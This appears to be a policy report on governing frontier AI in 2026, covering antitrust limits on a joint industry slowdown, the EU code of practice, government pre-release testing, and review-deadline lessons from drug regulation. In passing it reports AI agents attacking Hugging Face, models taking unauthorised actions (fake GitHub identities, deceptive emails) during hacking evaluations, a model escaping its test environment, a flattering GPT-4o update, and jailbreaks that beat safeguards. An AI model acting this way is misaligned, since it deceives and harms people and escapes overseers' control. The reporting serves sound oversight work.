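Support for the open letter by frontier lab employees varied by company. Figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind, and that xAI's staff were conspicuously absent. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

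The petition was legally safe. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The risk begins when companies do among themselves what they had asked the government to do. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged companies to do this, asking every frontier developer to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The letter gives the companies no legal protection, because a state can shield private firms from federal antitrust law only by adopting a clear policy of its own and actively supervising what the firms do under it.

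Amodei (2026) published his plan about a week later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal regardless of the damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his definition of pacing, companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

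His plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do alone. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan list the four levels of international agreement that he described, from easiest to hardest:

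1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of every model before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause

The second step of the plan raises antitrust problems because it requires competing companies to agree with one another. Antitrust law does not prevent agreements between governments. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing together would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes a joint slowdown attractive in the race models, but it also makes antitrust lawyers distrust one.

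Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei thought some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver of antitrust law. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

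Developers had meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This would go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for more safety regulation were sincere when they also wanted permission to agree on limits themselves. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want a law that binds everyone and permission to act until Congress passes it. But an exemption granted first would give the companies less reason to keep asking for the law.

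### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, in a federal court in northern California. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their theory that the slowdown made subscriptions less valuable. The consumers want a court order against the agreement and treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which the law would protect anyway.

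The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. Publicity does not make such an agreement lawful. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had proposed a truce with its main rival on a call with investors.

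Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. After *Professional Engineers*, they have little need to. But they must prove that the companies agreed about speed. Lehane confirmed joint work, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to delay anything. OpenAI had also paused its training in August, before Amodei's essay, and a company that slows down on its own does not violate antitrust law. The plaintiffs must then show that customers lost something, which may be difficult because OpenAI and Google both released new models in the two months after the lawsuit.

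Neither a ruling in the case nor an exemption had become public by early December 2026. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out of the market. Yet at the end of September the president had invited the same companies to sign an accord under which they would meet regularly to write safety standards. Such official encouragement gives them limited legal protection. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies pointed out that government officials had known of their buying programme, but the Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have made it legal.

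In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader power to pace the frontier. A law that limited each developer separately would achieve what he had wanted from the second step of his plan without requiring any company to reach an agreement with a competitor. He described the measures Anthropic had already taken as "voluntary and unilateral", and antitrust law allows measures of that kind.

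### The argument for an exemption

Supporters of an antitrust exemption for AI companies must first show that the law forbids worthwhile cooperation. Much useful cooperation is already legal, including joint research on safety and common technical standards. Companies need an exemption mainly for agreements about when to release models or how fast to improve them. The law is strictest about these agreements because they are the most likely to hurt customers. Supporters must therefore show that an agreed limit on the pace of development is valuable and that the government will not impose one itself.

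Even where cooperation is legal, fear of lawsuits could deter it. If a joint slowdown cost each of 100 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion. Treble damages would bring that to $3.6 billion, and a court could order any one of the companies to pay it all. In 2023 the reinsurer Munich Re left a climate alliance of insurers because of antitrust risk. So many members followed that the alliance closed the next year, though political pressure from Republican-led states also gave them a reason to leave.

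Antitrust law deterred OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind less, since they worked together for weeks without an exemption. But companies willing to talk may still refuse to sign a binding limit with penalties. An unenforced promise would fail in Gan's model, so fear of antitrust law could block the only kind of agreement likely to last.

People disagree about whether a slowdown would help the public. In Gan's model, delay helps only if safety researchers use the time to learn something that makes later models safer, and Amodei believes that today's models give them plenty to learn from. But Amodei also expects in his essay that AI will help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying such cures by a year would lead to more deaths. Opponents of a slowdown also fear that Chinese developers would carry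 on regardless.

An exemption would also leave companies to decide whether to slow down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk region they would not want to.

Critics mainly doubt that the companies would use an antitrust exemption only for safety. Aidan Gomez of Cohere feared that a few American companies would write the standards for everyone, and objected that they would also set the pace of AI development. Huamani and Chan report that he did not want "a small group of commercially aligned companies" to write the rules for such an important technology under the protection of a waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request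 for an exemption "a ruse" and want rules for how the companies conduct their safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

The suspicion has some basis, because a limit on how fast models improve can protect the leading firm. Suppose that Alder's model scores 100 on a capability measure and Birch's scores 80, and that both firms agree to improve by no more than 10% a year. After a year at that rate, the scores would be 110 and 88. Alder's lead would have grown from 20 points to 22, and Birch couldn't catch up unless Alder slowed down. A common ceiling of 110 would instead let Birch draw level while still stopping both firms from going further. Companies that wrote the rule themselves would have a strong interest in which version they chose, and the leader would prefer the limit on annual improvement.

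Firms have used safety rules to shut out a rival before. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would have competed with steel ones. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The steel producers might have won the case if a broad enough exemption from antitrust law had covered them.

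Congress could reduce this danger by opening meetings to smaller developers, having officials attend, and setting an expiry date for the exemption. The date would be important because exemptions tend to remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. Congress exempted insurers in 1945 and did not withdraw the exemption from health insurers until 2021.

Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. According to the Chamber, the largest group wanted no exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that major developers had already shown they could not be trusted to make AI safe, and preferred regulation before release. The Chamber, a business lobby, published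 a selection of anonymous answers without stating how many people had replied, so the survey cannot show how common each view is.

Two respondents disagreed about what existing law allows. One thought the rule of reason, as it stands, could handle legitimate cooperation. The other doubted that courts may weigh safety against a loss of competition at all after *Professional Engineers*, and feared that judges who did so would soon have to weigh many other social goals. If the second respondent is right, guidance would help companies with standards and shared tests but could not make an agreement to limit the pace of AI development lawful.

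### What developers can already do together

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Joint act | Antitrust risk | Existing legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Publication, or a research joint venture |
| Sharing warnings | Low if confined to safety | Agency guidance on cyber threats, or a business review letter |
| Setting common standards | Low to moderate | An open standards body |
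| Agreeing to delay launches | High | A business review letter, or preferably a government order |
| Agreeing to limit research | Highest | Government direction |

Developers that share test methods help one another find faults while still competing for customers. They can publish the methods. If some are too dangerous to publish, such as tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the companies can form a research joint venture. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge such a venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act does not protect a venture whose members agree to restrict their other research, so the companies could not use it to disguise a slowdown.

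Firms can also safely warn competitors about a danger, provided they don't reveal product plans. For example, a developer could tell its competitors that attackers had found a way around a safeguard. If it added that it would therefore postpone its next model until March, competitors could use that information to time their own launches. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their guidance does not cover other AI dangers.

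For those, companies can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both can take months, although the agencies promised to respond to urgent health proposals within seven days during the Covid-19 pandemic. A favourable letter would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. It would still reassure companies somewhat, especially because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

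Standards carry more antitrust risk because a company that cannot meet them may lose customers. A standards body can reduce that risk by admitting small developers and customers as well as the market leaders, and by balancing their votes so that no group can pack a meeting as the steel producers did. A 2004 law requires courts to judge standards bodies under the rule of reason and protects those bodies from treble damages, but that protection does not cover the companies that take part. Members should remain free to sell products that do not meet the standard. An agreement to boycott a developer that rejected it would be much closer to a cartel.

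The outcome of an antitrust case over an agreed delay could depend on how the agreement is worded. If developers agree that each will release a model only after it passes certain tests, they are setting a standard, and a developer that tests well can still launch first. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on that agreement. An agreement that no one will release a model before March removes the competition to be first, whatever the tests find. The department would be unlikely to approve it, since it resembles the common installation dates in the 1969 car case.

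An agreement to limit research would restrict competition further, because customers would never see the products that the companies chose not to develop. The companies would need government support for such an agreement. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims, including those brought by private plaintiffs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An administration that regards the developers' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to use the power for them, but the power already exists if the administration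 changes its mind after an accident.

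## Rules written and tests run jointly by government and industry

Companies run less antitrust risk by following a public rule than by making a private pact. But officials who write such a rule alone may not know enough about the companies' models. Co-regulation tries to solve both problems by having firms help write the rules or run the tests, while a public authority backs the result. Under self-regulation, such as the White House accord, each company judges whether it has kept its commitments. In ordinary command regulation, officials give orders without the firms' agreement, as the US government did when it cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable.

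Governments describe many schemes as partnerships, but the schemes differ in who can reject a product and what happens after a rejection. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented chatbot makers, help a regulator design a test of chatbots' answers about children's medicine doses. If the regulator can keep a chatbot that fails off the market, the firms have helped write a rule that binds them. If it can only send Alder a list of wrong answers, Alder still decides whether to launch, and children are little safer than under Alder's own policy.

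### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models. For example, a developer whose model poses a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act does not list the tests that would be enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on three drafts. The code was due in May 2025 and was published on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

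Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave them privileged access. But the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate, so the developers could not just wait for a text they liked. The Commission and the member states accepted the code at the start of August 2025.

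Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that follows this chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. It adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, and normally sends the AI Office a report by launch day. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. CSIS points out that the Act itself does not require them.

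Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to justify their own methods, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These benefits fall short of a safe harbour, which would protect companies from penalties if they met stated conditions, because the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

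The first list of signatories had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No Chinese developer was on the list. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, but it gives up a convenient way to prove that it does.

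Parts of the code are still unclear. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who inside it is responsible for managing systemic risk, and to give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret this commitment. It found that the measure most in need of clarification was the one that divides the work into risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study offers companies a checklist, but the AI Office would have trouble punishing a company for misreading a text so unclear that it needed a checklist.

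Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties, though it cannot fine a company merely for breaking a promise in the code. The office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. By December the office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser.

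No fine or forced withdrawal had become public by early December. In October the Commission was already facing criticism at home over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Four months is a short time to build a legal case. The office can block a model, but it is not required to approve one before launch, and it usually receives the developer's full safety report only when the model goes on sale. In practice it would have to order a popular product off the market, which is harder than blocking it before launch.

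### Government tests before release

The American and British governments test models earlier than that, but only with the developers' permission. The US testing body that became CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated them and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The 2024 announcement set no minimum testing period.

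The American and British institutes published two joint evaluations that year. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of them worked. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The reports came out four weeks after the Claude model went on sale and about two weeks after o1's release, so customers deciding whether to adopt either model at launch did not have the results.

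Government testers have had close access when developers wanted to give it. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given Britain's AISI accounts with some protections switched off, details of its unpublished safeguards, and versions of its models without the usual refusals. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said at the same time that one jailbreak the government testers found had led it to restructure its safeguards.

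Such repairs protect users, and they came much faster than any regulation. But none of these accounts mentions a postponed launch, and CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after the product was public. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives some evidence of lasting improvement. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they examined. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

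Both institutes have since lost influence. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI cannot require developers to submit models, and the government, in describing its approach, says that the institute is not responsible for developers' release decisions.

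CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had recently received an informal request to report to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) covers that request and refers to the body by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A tester that answers to politicians may find it hard to criticise a company they favour, or to clear one they dislike.

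Government tests can also cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls, which any public tester will need before handling such models.

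### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June was supposed to make early government access more regular. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who get it ahead of the public. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government must accept confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The order also rules out using these provisions to create any compulsory licence or approval.

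A rejected draft from May allowed a longer review of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The framework that the agencies agreed on with leading companies in August is unpublished, but Nolan pieced together some of its terms from press reports and people familiar with the framework. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Under it, companies should submit a model close to its final form. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so reviewers would not see the Chinese releases that most worry Washington.

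During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so these limits could slow a company's research as well as its sales. No other American testing arrangement does that, and it could also make companies less willing to volunteer.

Critics on several sides object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers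 from sharing models with other governments. If it does, that might help explain AISI's loss of access.

| Arrangement | What testers can see | How long they have | What the public learns | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The developer's report, and the model on request | No fixed period | Summaries from the developer, where needed | The Commission, usually after launch |
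| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release | No published minimum | Two joint reports in 2024, but no research now | Only the developer |
| UK AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whatever the developer agrees to | Selected findings | Only the developer |
| June 2026 order | The models with the strongest hacking abilities | Up to 30 days | Nothing guaranteed | Only the developer |

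On 30 November Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Six weeks is longer than the government's whole review period under the order, but Anthropic chose the delay and can end it.

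### Who should test, pay and decide

Several proposals in the summer of 2026 would have given government testing more force. On 10 June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release if the results were unacceptable.

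The companion framework from Anthropic (2026) is more cautious. It presents the power to block as a set of options that lawmakers could combine. For example, an agency might be allowed to act only on listed grounds, or might have to ask a court. One proposed ground is that the evaluator did not have enough time or access. A developer that rushed its testers could then have its launch blocked, whereas testers who depend on a developer's goodwill can only complain about short deadlines.

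Anthropic also addresses the danger that companies will pick lenient evaluators. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and an industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator would depend on one company. Axios expected the plan to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The plan exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a fast-growing challenger would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.

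OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers that deadline the plan's central weakness, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Khan also warns that developers would shape the test methods, since CAISI would work with them on the methods and use their own measurements. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan adds, the government could do the testing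 itself, perhaps faster than it could build a market of certified private assessors.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act would have large developers hire private verifiers licensed by CAISI. It would also raise CAISI's authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Many observers doubted the draft would pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

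The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, added a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew only on a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Because the power is only for emergencies, a model could reach users without any official having examined it.

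At the G7 summit in France that June, company heads offered governments a shared system of standards, including the American-led body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Its example is the Financial Action Task force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force cannot fine a bank, but it can blacklist a country that ignores its standards, which makes foreign finance harder for that country to obtain. Brookings discloses that it receives donations from Google and Meta.

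| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amodei | Independent evaluators or a public agency | Government or a pooled industry fund, among other options | A public agency, possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with outside assessors and auditors | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for their auditors | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers | Developers hire them | No approval stage, but courts could issue injunctions |
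| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Developers hire them | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| G7 standards offer | Not settled | Not settled | Nobody, unless governments add enforcement |

Like the state laws, the American plans all focus on catastrophes, so a chatbot that flattered a lonely teenager could still pass every test in them.

In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Google DeepMind and Anthropic again called for industry-led standards alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The companies argued that this could prevent a race to the bottom, but in Gan's model an unenforced joint promise would not prevent one.

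### Trials under relaxed rules

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited scale, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one for finance in 2016. A start-up with a new payment service, for example, could apply to test it on a few hundred customers for some months. The FCA could give the firm a restricted licence, advise it on the rules or waive some of them. The firm had to plan how it would protect its customers if the trial failed.

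The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds. It reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round had gone on to a wider launch. That figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had picked promising firms. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues measured the effect better by using the different dates at which firms entered. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and made the firm about 50% more likely to raise any.

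Investors evidently valued the FCA's attention. But fundraising measures how well firms did, and there is much less evidence on whether customers ended up with safer products. A regulator that has spent months helping a start-up may also become reluctant to see it fail.

Sandboxes suit AI products better than frontier models. In 2024, Utah's AI office agreed to give ElizaChat, a company building a mental health app for teenagers, time to correct certain breaches before it faced penalties. The office's wider study of such apps contributed to a 2025 law that restricts what any company's mental health chatbot may do with users' data. The EU's AI Act also provides for national sandboxes. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith escapes fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage.

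If a chatbot often got doses wrong, a trial with 500 customers would reveal it, but the trial would probably miss an error that affects one user in 100,000. Such a trial also offers no protection from a model that breaks out of its test environment, as an OpenAI model did.

### What deadlines did to drug approval

Drug regulation has the longest record of companies paying for government reviews with deadlines. In the 1980s American drug makers and patients complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency a fee for each application, which is now more than $4 million. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and in return accepts targets for review times. For most of the programme's history it has aimed to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months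 and 90% of urgent ones within six.

The FDA can meet the deadline by refusing to approve the drug. It then sends the company a letter listing what is wrong, and the company can try again. If the FDA misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. But every five years Congress must renew the fees that drug companies pay, so the agency has a strong reason to meet its targets.

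Review times roughly halved, which benefited patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked at the deadlines themselves in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). Decisions had bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

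- the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8)
- the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5)
- the odds that the maker would later discontinue a version of the drug were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5)

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that, by their own count, the differences were not statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and defended their conclusion. In a larger analysis published in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had cut short the last stage of discussion.

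*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a review deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Treatments reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as those with longer reviews. Speed alone therefore does not seem to be the danger. Reviewers probably approve easy cases quickly and are still working on doubtful ones as the deadline approaches.

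That explanation also weakens the case against deadlines, since a doubtful drug might have caused problems no matter when the FDA approved it. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so the studies cannot fully separate the effects of a hard case from those of a hurried decision. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that approvals surged in December and at the ends of months, and that drugs approved in those surges had more reports of serious side effects. The end of a month does not make a drug harder to evaluate, so this is better evidence that hurry itself does some harm.

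### A fixed review window for AI models

A 30-day window for AI would be about a tenth of the FDA's standard review time for drugs, and testers would start with less evidence. Drug companies submit results from years of trials in patients, while AI testers have to run many of their tests during the review, using methods that scientists still dispute.

The record of drug regulation supports a review deadline only if the reviewer can refuse approval. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer launch a model regardless of what CAISI found, even if CAISI had not finished its review. Suppose CAISI has enough staff to examine two models in any 30 days, and three arrive in the same week. This is likely, since OpenAI and Google released major models within days of each other in November 2026. The third model would go on sale without a completed review, so a developer that feared a bad result would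 have a reason to submit its model in a busy week. With a single 30-day extension, the third developer would lose a month of sales, but its users would get a tested product.

An unlimited extension would let officials hold up a company they disliked. Congress could require written reasons for each extension and let the developer appeal, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency orders. Like Gan's common rule, a window that applied to every developer would set each of them back less than a voluntary delay would.

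The 30 days should begin only when AI testers can use the model properly, because developers often give them slow or shared access. The FDA can similarly refuse to begin its review if an application is incomplete.

Updates are harder to handle. A drug maker needs the FDA's approval for major changes to a medicine it already sells, while AI developers change their models every few weeks. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was an update to a model that had been on sale for almost a year, so a review limited to new models would not have covered it. Reviewing every update for 30 days would overwhelm any agency and delay fixes that users need. OpenAI's blueprint calls for thresholds for when a changed model needs another review, but it does not propose any. A threshold based on hacking ability or computing power would not have triggered a review of the GPT-4o update, because the update changed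 the model's manner towards users.

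## Private bodies that oversee AI under a public regulator

A review before release protects users only if competent people can complete it. Governments have few testers, and AI companies can pay the same experts far more. Delegated oversight is one way to address this shortage: a private body supervises the companies, and a public regulator authorises that body and can overrule it. The private body charges fees and pays market salaries, so the regulator needs only enough staff to check its work.

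In one design, the industry funds a single body that writes and enforces the rules, and every company must join it. In the other, the government licenses several private auditors, and companies choose among them. American stockbrokers have worked under the first design since the 1930s, and most proposals for AI copy their system.

### How FINRA supervises brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that supervises more than 3,000 firms trading securities in the United States. A 1938 law, the Maloney Act, let brokers police one another under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. A firm that trades with the public must join and cannot choose a more lenient supervisor.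 Thomas, who argues for a similar body for AI, explains that the industry's fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC makes the final decision on them. A major change goes out for public comment and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. Its examiners inspect firms' records, and it can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

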